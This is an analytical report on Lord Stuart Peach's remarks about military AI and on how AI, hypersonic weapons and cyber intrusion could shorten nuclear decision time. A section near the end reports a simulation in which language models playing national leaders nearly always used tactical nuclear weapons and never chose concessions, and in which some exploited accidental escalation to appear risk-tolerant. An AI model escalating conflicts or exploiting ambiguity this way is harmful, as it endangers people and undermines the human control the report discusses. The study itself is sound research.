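# Stuart Peach on AI, decision speed, deterrence and strategic stability

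## Stuart Peach and what he has said about artificial intelligence

Air Chief Marshal Stuart Peach, now Lord Peach, is a retired Royal Air Force officer who headed the British armed forces from 2016 to 2018. He then chaired the NATO Military Committee, the body of national defence chiefs that advises the alliance's political council, until June 2021. Since November 2022 he has sat in the House of Lords as a crossbencher, a member who belongs to no party. He has said little publicly about artificial intelligence. He spoke or wrote about it on at least six occasions between December 2017 and July 2024, usually in a sentence or two, and mostly as something British or NATO forces ought to be using.

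Those remarks touch on a larger debate about AI and nuclear risk, which relies on three terms. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack because the attack would fail or do the attacker more harm than good. Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first or escalate to nuclear use in a crisis. Decision time is the minutes or hours leaders have to respond after learning of a possible attack. Britain's nuclear-armed submarines show how the three connect. One is always on patrol, so an enemy cannot expect to destroy the whole force by surprise, and a prime minister who trusts the submarine to survive has less need to answer a warning within minutes.

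### Career

Peach was born in Walsall in 1956, joined the RAF in 1974 and trained as a navigator. He flew first in Canberra reconnaissance aircraft and from 1982 in the ground-attack version of the Tornado. In 1984 he moved to a squadron in West Germany, where NATO air forces faced those of the Warsaw Pact. In the 1990s he commanded a Tornado squadron whose tasks included suppressing enemy air defences.

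He then spent six years in intelligence. According to *Air Chief Marshal Lord Peach KG GBE KCB DL*, a biography from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, he directed intelligence collection at the Ministry of Defence from 2003 to 2006. For the next three years he was Chief of Defence Intelligence and deputy chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. After running British operations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, he became the first head of Joint Forces Command in December 2011. The command brought together functions that the army, navy and air force share, including intelligence, communications and cyber operations. These are the parts of a military that handle the most data, so Peach came to AI with more relevant experience than most officers of his rank.

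As chairman of NATO's Military Committee, Peach commanded no troops. He told the Defense Writers Group (2019), a circle of Washington defence reporters, that he was "the only elected military official in the world", chosen by the defence chiefs of the 29 member states. According to RUSI's podcast episode *Evolving, Adopting and Adapting Alliance Strategy*, he led NATO's military staffs in writing a new Military Strategy. His formal statements from those years mostly report what the defence chiefs had agreed. His own opinions are easier to find in his answers to questions and his speeches to British audiences. He later served as the prime minister's envoy to the Western Balkans from December 2021 to March 2025, according to *Air Chief Marshal The Lord Stuart Peach KB GBE KCB DL*, a speaker's biography from the London arms fair DSEI.

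### Remarks as head of the British armed forces

In his *Annual Chief of the Defence Staff Lecture 2017*, given at RUSI on 14 December 2017, Peach (2017) said Britain was "not at the forefront" of adopting AI or "algorithmic warfare", a loose term for using software to sort military data and to propose or direct action. "But we need to be," he added. He was discussing the fall in the pound and the rising price of complex equipment, and he presented AI as a way of becoming "not just more efficient but more effective", without naming a system or a task.

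Just before that, he had asked the armed forces to "take some risk" on new technology that industry had already proven. Earlier in the lecture he had called for "big bets" on what might work, for new equipment in months instead of years, and for some risk-taking in test and evaluation. He was speaking of equipment in general, and may have been thinking only of low-risk uses such as software for stores and maintenance. But he did not suggest in the lecture that AI might need slower or stricter testing than other equipment.

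His farewell speech six months later was more specific. At Policy Exchange, another London think tank, Admiral Lord West, a former head of defence intelligence, asked whether Britain or Putin was drawing on the experience of the Political Warfare Executive, which ran British propaganda against the Axis in the Second World War. Peach (2018), in *Valedictory Address as Chief of the Defence Staff*, replied that the structures were right but that he wanted to do more with open sources, meaning material anyone can obtain, such as news reports and public posts. He said using them "doesn't come naturally" to intelligence agencies and pointed to Estonia, which had built a centre for the work. He called this work "a classic area" in which the armed forces could take greater advantage of AI and of machine learning, the branch of AI where software learns patterns from data.

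This is the most concrete use Peach has named for AI, and it is sensible because no staff of analysts can read everything that people publish during a crisis. But he wanted the sources to be "trusted and verified", and he did not say whether the software or the analysts would verify them. Software that collects reports faster than anyone can check them would make an intelligence officer's job harder.

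### The exchange of November 2019

Peach's longest public discussion of AI was at a Defense Writers Group session in Washington on 13 November 2019. A reporter from *Defense Daily*, a trade newspaper, asked how NATO was thinking about using AI to help with its decision-making and improve coordination among its members, and also raised the "ethical implications that have to be worked through".

Peach answered mainly by describing how the work was organised. A NATO command in Norfolk, Virginia, was holding workshops on innovation and on how the alliance would adopt AI, and officials had recently held an away day on it in Belgium. He wanted small firms and universities involved as well as large companies. He said NATO was "right on the edge now of exciting innovation" and "quite close" to actually using AI "for peaceful purposes in support of a defensive alliance". When the reporter asked for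 detail, he said the aim was to turn ideas into practical projects that could help with command and control (how commanders direct their forces), resilience and logistics.

On ethics, he offered only the phrases "the right purposes" and "peaceful purposes", which describe what the alliance wants AI for but not who answers for a machine's mistake, or how far a commander should rely on a recommendation that nobody has time to examine. He also named command and control as a use without explaining what AI would do there. That could include both drafting a routine order and recommending a target, which carry very different dangers. These gaps may not mean much, since this was the last question of the session and the moderator closed it after a single follow-up.

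Peach was almost certainly describing work by Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command in Norfolk that develops the alliance's future capabilities. Defense Daily credited the work to NATO's other command there, Joint Force Command Norfolk, which had been activated that July. Earlier in the session Peach had described Joint Force Command Norfolk as a small headquarters whose main job was reinforcement across the Atlantic, and had named Allied Command Transformation as the place where NATO works out its future investments. In his answer on AI he credited "General [inaudible], the commander down in Norfolk". A vice admiral led Joint Force Command Norfolk. The head of Allied Command Transformation was General André Lanata, whom Peach introduced by that title two months later in opening remarks published by NATO (2020).

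The distinction affects how one reads the remark, because work on AI for command and control at an operational headquarters would suggest that use in the field was near, while workshops at a development command suggest an earlier stage. Part of what the command has built since is clerical. NATO Allied Command Transformation says it created AI FELIX, a digital assistant, to reduce repetitive staff work and improve the handling of knowledge across NATO. The command presents its prototypes as evidence that AI can "accelerate decision-making", a claim about speed that Peach did not make in 2019.

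### The last NATO years and the House of Lords

Peach's formal statements as chairman seldom mention AI. He did not mention it in his report on the defence chiefs' January 2020 meeting (Peach, 2020) or in his *Opening remarks* to their September meeting (Peach, 2020). In his *Opening Remarks* to the January 2021 meeting (Peach, 2021), he called innovation "an essential part of deterrence and defence" but again did not mention AI. Garamone's Pentagon news report on Peach's final meeting, in May 2021, *Military Committee Enthusiastically Welcomes NATO 2030 Proposals*, listed disruptive technologies among the threats to the alliance, alongside cyberattacks and nuclear proliferation.

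Peach (2021) did use the term in an essay that same month, *NATO Electronic Warfare and Cyberspace Resilience*, where he wrote that NATO must consider new technologies to enable its defence "in the digital age, and in the age of artificial intelligence". He called the pace of technological change one of the alliance's biggest challenges and objected to the label "emerging" for technologies that opponents were already using. The essay is about jamming and cyber defence, however, and does not mention AI again. Scott (2021), in an article from the same month, *NATO Confronts the Challenge of a Congested and Contested Spectrum*, quoted Peach at length on electronic warfare and also included a passage on AI in radars and radios that adjust themselves to a crowded spectrum. That passage could be mistaken for Peach's, but it comes from a NATO report on technology trends.

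Peach also touched on AI in two interviews during his last weeks in the post, though both accounts are second-hand. Knight (2021), announcing the first, a conversation with the interviewer John Kedar, wrote that Peach discussed how NATO was adapting to "the plethora of sensors and AI" and how a shift "from data to knowledge" would help commanders. This fits his 2018 answer, which presented AI as a remedy for having more information than people can absorb. The second interview, with the *Financial Times* in June 2021, concerned China. As quoted in *China’s rapid military evolution shocking, says senior NATO officer*, Peach found it shocking how quickly China had built ships and how much it had invested in cyber and information management, "not least facial recognition". Facial recognition depends on machine learning, so this is the nearest he came to describing a rival's AI, but his worry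 was the scale of the investment.

Peach made all of these remarks before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. His first speeches in the Lords, in 2023, dealt with Ukraine, resilience and the AUKUS submarine programme and did not mention AI. He returned to AI on 25 July 2024, in the debate that followed the King's Speech. Listing lessons from the war in Ukraine, he told the House that space and AI "are now not distant dreams; they are reality", and that Britain needed a strategy for them (Peach, 2024, *King’s Speech*).

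Peach was agreeing with another peer, Lord Craig, who had made the point earlier in the debate, and he did not say what such a strategy should contain. The remark differs a little from his earlier ones. In 2017 he wanted Britain to adopt AI faster, but by 2024 he took its military use for granted and asked the government to decide what to do about it, which could include limiting AI as well as buying it.

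### AI and the speed of decisions

Peach often talks about speed, but he usually means the speed of institutions. In his 2018 farewell, he compared the defence bureaucracy to a supertanker and said the forces should be able to "drag technology to the front line more quickly". He made the same complaint in his 2017 lecture and 2021 essay. Slow procurement is a different problem from a president having only ten minutes to judge a radar warning.

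A few of Peach's remarks do concern fast-moving events. Peach (2021), reporting on the January meeting of defence chiefs, described security challenges that grow from local to international "in a short space of time". In a statement that NATO published in September 2020, he noted that Russia had made hypersonic weapons (missiles or gliders that manoeuvre in the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound) operational and called its new systems "clearly a concern". In Washington in 2019, well before the question on AI, he told the Defense Writers Group how hard it had become to verify claims from the battlefield quickly enough. He did not connect any of these remarks to AI. His 2018 answer about open sources comes closest to linking AI with speed, because he wanted the intelligence agencies to be "up to speed with what's going on in the world" and thought AI could help. But he was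 describing speed as a benefit in knowing what is happening, and did not mention having to respond.

Peach does not argue in any of these speeches, statements and essays, from the RUSI lecture of December 2017 to the Lords debate of July 2024, that AI or hypersonic weapons shorten the time for a nuclear decision. In 2017, 2018 and 2024 he spoke about both the British nuclear deterrent and AI in the same appearance, but each time he treated them separately. He may have made the connection elsewhere, for instance in his speeches and interviews of 2025 and 2026, but these texts are not grounds for attributing it to him.

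Others have made the point explicitly. In a 2022 report, Wilton Park, the British Foreign Office's conference centre, argued that decisions will have to become "far faster" if deterrence is to work, and named AI, hypersonic missiles and drone swarms among the reasons. It added that ambiguous attacks using quite simple technology can also shorten the time available for decisions. Dominika Kunertova wrote for the Atlantic Council in March 2026 that military AI was moving from marginal experiments to the core of how NATO fights and makes critical decisions. She judged that it creates no new kinds of vulnerability but does create more room for human error and miscalculation.

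## How faster warning, analysis and attack could lead nuclear powers to miscalculate

Speed could lead to nuclear error if reports reach a headquarters faster than its staff can check them, an opponent jams or breaks into the networks that carry them, and a leader with only minutes to judge the remaining information misreads the enemy's intentions. In Washington in 2019 and in Canberra in 2024, Peach spoke about unverified reports, vulnerable networks and the difficulty of reading intent. He did not join them into one argument or apply them to a nuclear warning on either occasion.

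### Peach on verification, jamming and intent

At the 2019 session of the Defense Writers Group, a CNN reporter asked Peach how the nature of war had changed. He replied, in part, that the quest for truth on the battlefield had become "ever more elusive", because digital platforms spread claims before anyone can establish what happened. He had felt this most as head of the British armed forces, when troops died on operations and the chain of command had to inform their families. He wanted better verification and was partly asking the journalists in the room to help.

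The comparison with social media is limited because an officer watching for missiles works from radar and satellite data, which strangers cannot simply post online. But a leader in a crisis would see both kinds of report at once, and a false claim of an explosion could make a false radar track more believable, though Peach did not make this argument.

Asked about Chinese-made 5G equipment, Peach said that NATO's own networks ultimately rely on civilian infrastructure and so need the security and "built in resilience" of a military system. He was talking about the alliance's communications in general and did not mention the sensors and links that would report a nuclear attack.

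Five years later, in *Keynote Address*, Peach (2024) told an air power conference in Canberra that "the era of electronic warfare is back". Electronic warfare means jamming, deceiving or intercepting an opponent's radio, radar and navigation signals. He said Western aircraft had for years met little interference until the last stretch before a target, but should now expect a "denied environment", where the enemy blocks the signals they depend on. When a radar goes blank in those conditions, the cause could be jamming, a fault or the start of an attack. Peach instead drew a lesson about command, praising the Ukrainians for trusting junior commanders to carry out the mission in such conditions.

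Peach also told the audience that they had to understand an enemy's intent as well as measure its capabilities. He admitted that he had at times believed Putin would not invade Ukraine. Peach had visited the country often and had once run Britain's military intelligence, so neither ignorance nor haste explains the mistake. Extra time, whether minutes or months, does not guarantee that anyone reads an opponent correctly.

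Peach came closest to discussing nuclear miscalculation in an answer about China. He said that Russia's statements on nuclear operations, as opposed to nuclear deterrence, "could be themselves destabilising", and that NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, had called them irresponsible the day before. Peach did not explain how such statements could be destabilising. One way is that after a nuclear threat, people are more likely to interpret an ambiguous signal, such as an unexplained radar track, as an attack.

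### How many minutes a leader has

Decision time is what remains of the warning once a government has done the work that must come before and after the decision itself:

decision time = warning time − (assessment + consultation + transmission)

Warning time runs from the first detection of an attack to its arrival. Assessment establishes whether the attack is real, consultation brings the leader and advisers together, and transmission carries the order to the forces. The table is an example with invented figures, in minutes.

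| Case | Warning | Assessment | Consultation | Transmission | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower attack | 30 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Faster attack | 12 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −3 |
| Faster attack, AI speeds up assessment | 12 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

In the second case, the missiles land three minutes before an order could reach the forces, even if the leader decides instantly. Software that cut assessment from five minutes to one would give the leader one minute to decide. AI can therefore lengthen a state's decision time, but an opponent's speed can cancel the gain. If the opponent then fielded a weapon that cut the warning from 12 minutes to 8, the order would again be three minutes too late.

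Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that faster recognition of a launch could "buy back time" for a leader to think and could ease the pressure to act on a false alarm. AI might also give earlier warning by spotting unusual preparations before a launch, which could be worth far more than four minutes saved after it. According to Defense One (2026), NATO is looking to use AI to watch satellite footage for changes in military activity, in a project called SINBAD.

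But the saved minutes help only if the software is right. Officers who check its answer use up the time saved, and those who don't may pass on an error sooner. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko indicated an incoming American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Oko did not use machine learning, but Horowitz sees two ways in which AI could remove this human check. A state that trusted its algorithm completely might cut the number of watch officers. Or the officer might stay but defer to the machine, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

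The second danger has experimental support. Horowitz cites work by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, missing events it failed to flag and following its wrong advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. A missile-warning algorithm would probably be less dependable than that aid, because developers have no large set of real nuclear attacks to train it on and would have to use simulated ones.

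Too little trust can also do harm. If operators ignore a good system because earlier versions failed, they lose the time it could have given them by showing that an alarm is false. Horowitz expects militaries to go through overconfidence and then excessive doubt before their trust matches what the technology can do.

### Late detection and cyber intrusion

Warning time depends on how far away a sensor can detect the weapon. A ballistic missile climbs far above the atmosphere and then falls along a predictable path. A hypersonic glider separates from its rocket and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere. *An Operator's View on the Hypersonic Threat* (Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson, 2025), written at a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, gives its typical altitude as 20 to 60 kilometres. Because the glider flies lower than a long-range ballistic missile, the curve of the Earth hides it from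 ground radar for longer.

An object at height h comes over the horizon at a distance of roughly √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres. A glider at 40 kilometres would appear about 710 kilometres away and cover that distance in four minutes at 3 kilometres per second, around ten times the speed of sound. A ballistic warhead at a height of 1,000 kilometres is above the horizon from more than 3,000 kilometres away. Even at twice the glider's speed, it would give more than twice the warning time.

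These figures apply to a state that relies on ground radar. Satellites that detect the heat of a rocket launch may pick up the glider's booster, giving the defender early warning but not showing where the weapon is heading. Hypersonic cruise missiles, which stay under power and can fly even lower, have no such conspicuous launch, though their engines and hot skin give off a strong infrared signal. The term "hypersonic" also covers weapons that behave more conventionally. Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson point out that Russia's Kinzhal is technically a ballistic missile with very little ability to manoeuvre.

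They describe air-defence crews who have "mere seconds" to identify a target and choose whether to fire, often without knowing if the warhead is nuclear. A president deciding whether to retaliate faces a different choice and usually has much more time, but the same uncertainty about the warhead and the target. One of their remedies, acquiring weapons that can destroy enemy launchers before they fire, creates a problem that also applies to nuclear decisions. They accept that striking first risks escalation, and an opponent who expects such a strike has a reason to launch sooner. Peach's remarks on Russian hypersonic weapons do not cover detection.

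A cyber intrusion can lead to miscalculation even when no missile has been launched. Suppose one state breaks into another's warning network to learn whether the other is preparing an attack. The second state finds the intruder but cannot tell whether the aim is to watch the network or to blind it, because the same access allows both. If its leaders assume the worst, they may put their forces on higher alert, and the first state then sees what looks like preparation for an attack. This is one form of a broader problem that Ben Buchanan named the cybersecurity dilemma, in which one state adds a capability for defence and others see a threat and respond in kind. In *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026), Luba Zatsepina, a scholar of international relations, argues that AI makes the dilemma more acute because outsiders can hardly verify what an AI system is for.

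Hackers might also feed false data to a warning algorithm. The danger is greater where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack on a shared communications link, meant to win a conventional battle, could look like the start of a nuclear war. Peach's call for secure and resilient networks is relevant to these risks, but he did not discuss how a state might misread an intrusion.

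### Insecure forces and misread intentions

The subtraction in the table matters most to a leader who believes the order to retaliate must go out before the missiles land. It matters much less to a state with a second-strike capability, meaning it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, as Britain can with its submarines. Horowitz's main prediction is therefore that the more confident a state is in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. He suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting than the United States does.

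AI could weaken that confidence by helping an attacker find mobile missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts this will happen soon. An attacker would have to track many launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and would need vast numbers of sensors and much better batteries to follow submarines. But states act on what they believe about their forces, so the fear of being found could be enough to weaken their confidence.

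He also worries about conventional war. If AI speeds up the fighting, a government may fear defeat before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning, firing before the incoming missiles arrive, or authorize lower commanders in advance to launch. Peach's advice in Canberra to trust junior commanders suits a brigade that has lost its radio link. Applying it to nuclear forces, which Peach did not suggest, would be dangerous.

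Horowitz concedes that no empirical evidence yet settles whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely. His prediction is still useful because it identifies which states to watch, and because observers could eventually prove it wrong.

James Johnson is more certain of the danger. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, a policy note for a commission that the Dutch government set up, Johnson (2025) argues that AI shortens the time for decisions and illustrates this with two fictional wars over Taiwan. In the first, the "2030 Flash War", a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel. Each side's AI treats the other's response as aggression, and within 48 hours the crisis becomes a limited nuclear exchange. In the second, an American ship's AI mistakes Chinese reconnaissance drones for an attack and destroys several of them. China's systems recommend a nuclear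 demonstration, which goes ahead before human operators fully understand the situation.

The scenarios show how such a war could happen but not how likely it is, because Johnson wrote the machines' mistakes into the plot. The second also depends on a government letting software carry out a nuclear act, which several nuclear powers have said they will not do. The 48 hours are also much longer than the warning of a missile attack. In the first scenario, time for diplomacy runs short, and governments could protect that time by pausing operations or keeping a telephone line open. Neither would help a leader with only 12 minutes. A footnote in Johnson offers better evidence. In a recent wargame about Taiwan run by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, each side unknowingly crossed the other's red lines, an error that does not require AI.

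Erica Lonergan of Columbia University thinks the subject suffers from "a great deal of hype". Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that military AI will have no uniform effect because it covers too many different uses. Speed, for example, can both help and harm deterrence, which she says needs a credible threat and an assurance that an opponent who holds back will escape punishment. A very fast strike makes the threat harder to evade, but it weakens the assurance if nobody could halt the strike once the opponent had backed down.

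Lonergan also expects that better information about an opponent's intentions will help deterrence, as long as the algorithms are reliable. But she cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may help deception more than detection. Better deception would help stability if it hid submarines from an attacker, but harm it if it filled a warning centre with false signals.

Zatsepina is concerned with inadvertent escalation, in which one side takes a deliberate step and the other sees it as more aggressive than intended, even if nothing malfunctions. She argues that Russia and the West are prone to this because they mean different things by deterrence. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and covers active and pre-emptive measures as well as threats. Under its 2024 nuclear policy, Russia also aims to keep opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of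 retaliation. Software built on Western assumptions might classify a Russian signal of restraint as preparation for attack, and Russian software could make the reverse mistake.

Zatsepina's argument helps explain Peach's remark in Canberra, where he separated statements about nuclear operations from nuclear deterrence. Russian strategists may regard such statements as part of deterrence, but that does not make the statements any safer. Peach and Zatsepina both describe a gap between what a speaker intends and what a listener hears, though only Zatsepina connects it to AI.

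Zatsepina's analysis is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. She acknowledges that human analysts already misread Russian doctrine, so software should be judged by whether it would do worse. It could repeat one mistaken assumption across every assessment, but a careful developer could also train it to consider several readings of the same move. She says the hopeful cases for AI depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust. This is too sweeping, because a state can improve its own detection of false alarms without an opponent's trust or consent.

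### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

In the most detailed recent experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers: GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Newer models have since replaced all three. The experiment consisted of 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

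In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for military targets in the area of fighting. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which would strike the opponent's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 picked a lower step that the game's accident rule then raised to all-out war.

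The accident rule comes closest to the problem of false warning. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. The model that made the move was told that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the result and could not tell it from deliberate escalation. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Some models then tried to benefit from their own accidents, reasoning that they now looked more willing to take risks.

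GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons more often, and won more often, when games had a deadline. In games without a stated final turn, it used them 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. Claude won fewer games with a deadline, two of six compared with all six without one. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be aggressive in another, which matters to any military that tests a system only in calm conditions.

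The results are much weaker evidence of how often real crises would turn nuclear. There were only 21 games, and no humans played under the same rules for comparison. Each deadline was also tied to a particular scenario, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the scenario's other features. The scoring is a bigger problem, because each turn gave territory to the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear use damaged both sides' forces, but victory depended mainly on territory. Escalation was therefore often good play, and the 95% figure partly measures the models' skill at the game.

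The deadlines also set a last turn without shortening the time for thought, as the models went through the same stages of reasoning on every turn before it. The study therefore tested how a model behaves when it is about to lose its last chance, a position like that of a leader who fears losing the nuclear force. Petrov, by contrast, had to judge a doubtful warning within minutes. Testing that would mean giving players the same warning with less and less time to assess it.

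## Credible deterrence, talks with Russia and human control of weapons

Peach's remedies for the danger from Russia predate AI. In March 2019 he told Defense News that NATO had to show it was serious about deterrence, prepared to defend itself and willing to continue dialogue. In later speeches he added that technology cannot replace people, which is not the same as demanding that people control every weapon.

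### Making deterrence credible

In Canberra in 2024, Peach said that deterrence has to be credible to work, and that forward presence and scale help make it credible. Forward presence means stationing forces close to the border they would defend, and scale means being able to assemble and move large forces. Parallel Parliament's *UK–EU Defence and Security Co-operation* (2025), a page that collects his Lords speeches, includes a November 2023 speech in which he made the point about scale more briefly, saying that "mass matters".

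A small force at the border cannot stop a large army by itself, so deterrence also depends on whether forces at home can arrive in time to fight. In 2019 Peach told the Defense Writers Group about an American initiative to have 30 battalions, 30 air squadrons and 30 ships available within 30 days. A *New York Times* reporter asked whether smaller allies could supply their share, since larger ones such as Britain seemed to be filling the gaps. Peach said NATO was now delivering "a culture of readiness", but he gave no figures for any country. Even if allies met the 30-day target, their forces could arrive too late to stop an attacker from seizing a strip of land in three days.

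Peach said in Canberra that forward presence implies readiness to defend a border and does not threaten Russia. That is NATO's intention. Russian officials had often told him that the alliance was aggressive and expanding, and he warned his audience not to "swallow the Russian narrative". He may well be right about the history, but a Russian general who believes that narrative will see the same troops as preparation for an attack. NATO can reduce this risk by choosing forces such as infantry and air defences, which are harder to mistake for a first strike than long-range missiles.

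Peach announced on 22 May 2019 that the defence chiefs had agreed a new military strategy, Agence Europe reported. He later called it NATO's first since 1967, when the alliance adopted "flexible response", the policy of meeting an attack at whatever level seemed necessary, up to nuclear weapons. In Canberra he described such strategies as a "handrail" for an unpredictable future, but said they are not much use without a plan. NATO keeps the 2019 text secret, so outsiders cannot tell how it treats nuclear escalation or whether it mentions AI.

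In July 2024 Peach told the Lords that "we need to raise the nuclear IQ in our country". He did not explain the phrase, which defence officials generally use to mean how well people understand nuclear weapons and deterrence. The rest of his sentence, about bringing "more focus to nuclear deterrence", suggests that he mainly wanted attention and support for the British force. A public that knows why the submarines exist may be more willing to pay for them. Strategic stability depends more specifically on ministers and officers who have practised handling a doubtful warning and know how an opponent might misread their response. Peach's phrase could include such training, but he did not ask for it.

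### The intelligence release of 2022

Peach gave an example that challenges his own approach. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Britain and other allies published intelligence about its plans. In Canberra, Peach called this an attempt at deterrence by denial, which means convincing an opponent that an attack will not succeed. He said it "didn't work" because Putin was pursuing war as a policy, as the tsars and the Soviet Union had done.

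The label does not quite fit, because publishing an invasion plan takes away surprise and makes a false pretext less believable but does not make the invasion harder to carry out. Putin could know that the world was watching and still expect to win. To deter him by denial, the allies would have had to persuade him that Ukraine could hold out. A questioner in Canberra came close to this point, suggesting that Russia might have been more hesitant if it had known how resilient and inventive Ukrainians would be. Peach called it a great question but answered only the part about whether Britain had mobilised its own society.

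He said the release was also meant to convince people who doubted that Putin would invade. Convincing them can be reason enough to publish a warning, since it gives governments time to prepare. Peach said the release had at least "provided a check step", but he did not explain what it had checked.

Lord de Mauley, who chaired the Lords committee on defence, drew a broader conclusion in September 2024, saying that "our deterrence strategy towards Russia clearly failed", as quoted by WiredGov. His committee had just finished an inquiry into the war in Ukraine, to which Peach gave evidence. According to the Human Security Centre's *House of Lords committee report on the lessons of the Russia-Ukraine war* (2024), the committee found that the British Army lacked the mass for a long, intense war and that Britain had only a limited ability to counter air and missile attacks. Both findings support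 Peach's argument about scale.

But Ukraine was outside NATO, and no ally had promised to fight for it, so the invasion is weak evidence of whether NATO troops in Estonia would deter an attack there. Russia has not attacked Estonia, but that doesn't prove the troops deter it, because Russia may never have planned to attack. If Peach's explanation means that Putin went to war regardless of the consequences, no deterrent would work on him, and forward forces would be useful only for fighting. Peach's continued faith in deterrence makes sense if Putin does weigh the consequences and expected an easy victory in Ukraine.

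### Talks with Russia

At the Defense Writers Group in 2019, a reporter from the Russian state news agency TASS asked whether NATO and Russia were going back to a Cold War relationship. Peach replied that deterrence requires credible forces, and that the "second part" was continued dialogue. He said that NATO's secretary-general chaired the NATO-Russia Council, which the Russian ambassador attended, and that senior NATO officers, including Peach himself, spoke to General Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's General Staff. Peach called the military contacts important and structured, but "not business as usual", because NATO did not recognise the annexation of Crimea.

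Such contacts let a general telephone his counterpart to ask about an unannounced exercise or a stray aircraft before his staff assume the worst. Peach gave no example of this happening. When Defense News asked whether Russia responded enough for him to feel that there was progress, he answered that the meetings were regular, which did not address whether there was progress.

His account in Canberra was less encouraging. He said that many of his discussions with Russian leaders had essentially been about freedom of navigation, a norm he now considered under attack. He also said that "we stopped engaging" when Russia took Crimea in 2014, which seems to contradict what he had told the reporters in 2019. He was probably referring to practical cooperation, which NATO ended in 2014 while keeping political and military channels with Russia open. He may also have been thinking of Britain's own contacts.

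The NATO-Russia Council met on 12 January 2022, six weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, and did not prevent the invasion. The meeting was a fair test of whether talks can dissuade a leader who has chosen war, but not of whether they can prevent an accidental war. Peach recommends both a strong force, which may stop a deliberate attack, and a working channel to Russia, which may stop a mistake from leading to war.

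### Treaties, and the missing proposal on AI

In 2019, reporters also asked Peach about two treaties that were in trouble. One, the Open Skies Treaty, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Peach insisted that it was "not a matter for NATO", but when pressed he called it "a mutual benefit", because members flew over Russia and Russia flew over them. A country that can photograph its neighbour's bases has less reason to imagine an army gathering there. But the treaty required 72 hours' notice of a mission, so the flights could calm a fear that had built up over weeks but not one caused by a radar alarm.

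The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Peach said it was gone "because of Russia's failure to comply". NATO agreed that Russia had broken the treaty, and Russia denied it. Peach left out that the United States formally decided to withdraw, and that Washington was also worried about China, which the treaty did not bind. He also did not mention that the loss of the treaty matters for decision time, because missiles based in Europe can reach their targets much sooner than those fired from another continent.

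Little of that system remains in late 2026. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019. The United States left Open Skies in 2020 and Russia in 2021, though the treaty continues among the other members. New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor treaty ready.

Peach defended these arrangements, but he did not propose arms control for AI, which would mean asking states to limit what their software may do, in his 2019 interviews, in Canberra or in his main Lords speeches. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Peach Alert Sample* (2026) lists five contributions he made in the chamber between March 2024 and the start of May 2026, none of them in a debate on AI or arms control. The subject could have come up when he gave evidence to two Lords inquiries, recorded in the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Implications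 of the war in Ukraine for UK Defence* (2024) and the House of Lords European Affairs Committee's *The UK-EU reset* (2025), though neither inquiry was about AI.

The most prominent diplomacy on human control of weapons has been between the United States and China. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement, so it is unclear which decisions it covers or what counts as human involvement.

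### People, machines and the decision to fire

In his first Lords speech, in January 2023, Peach said that "technology is not a substitute for the Armed Forces". He thought it should add to mass, motivated people, equipment and a sense of purpose. In Canberra he admitted that he had belonged to a military generation that saw technology as a substitute for people in the 1990s, but said, "I am not sure that is altogether true now."

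This argument is about the size and make-up of a force, not human control, which is the requirement that people rather than machines decide to use force. An army of any size could require an officer to approve every shot or let software choose its targets. A government could therefore follow Peach's advice completely without settling who authorises an attack.

In December 2023, a House of Lords committee called for human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life, according to the UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. The committee also wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications (the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons).

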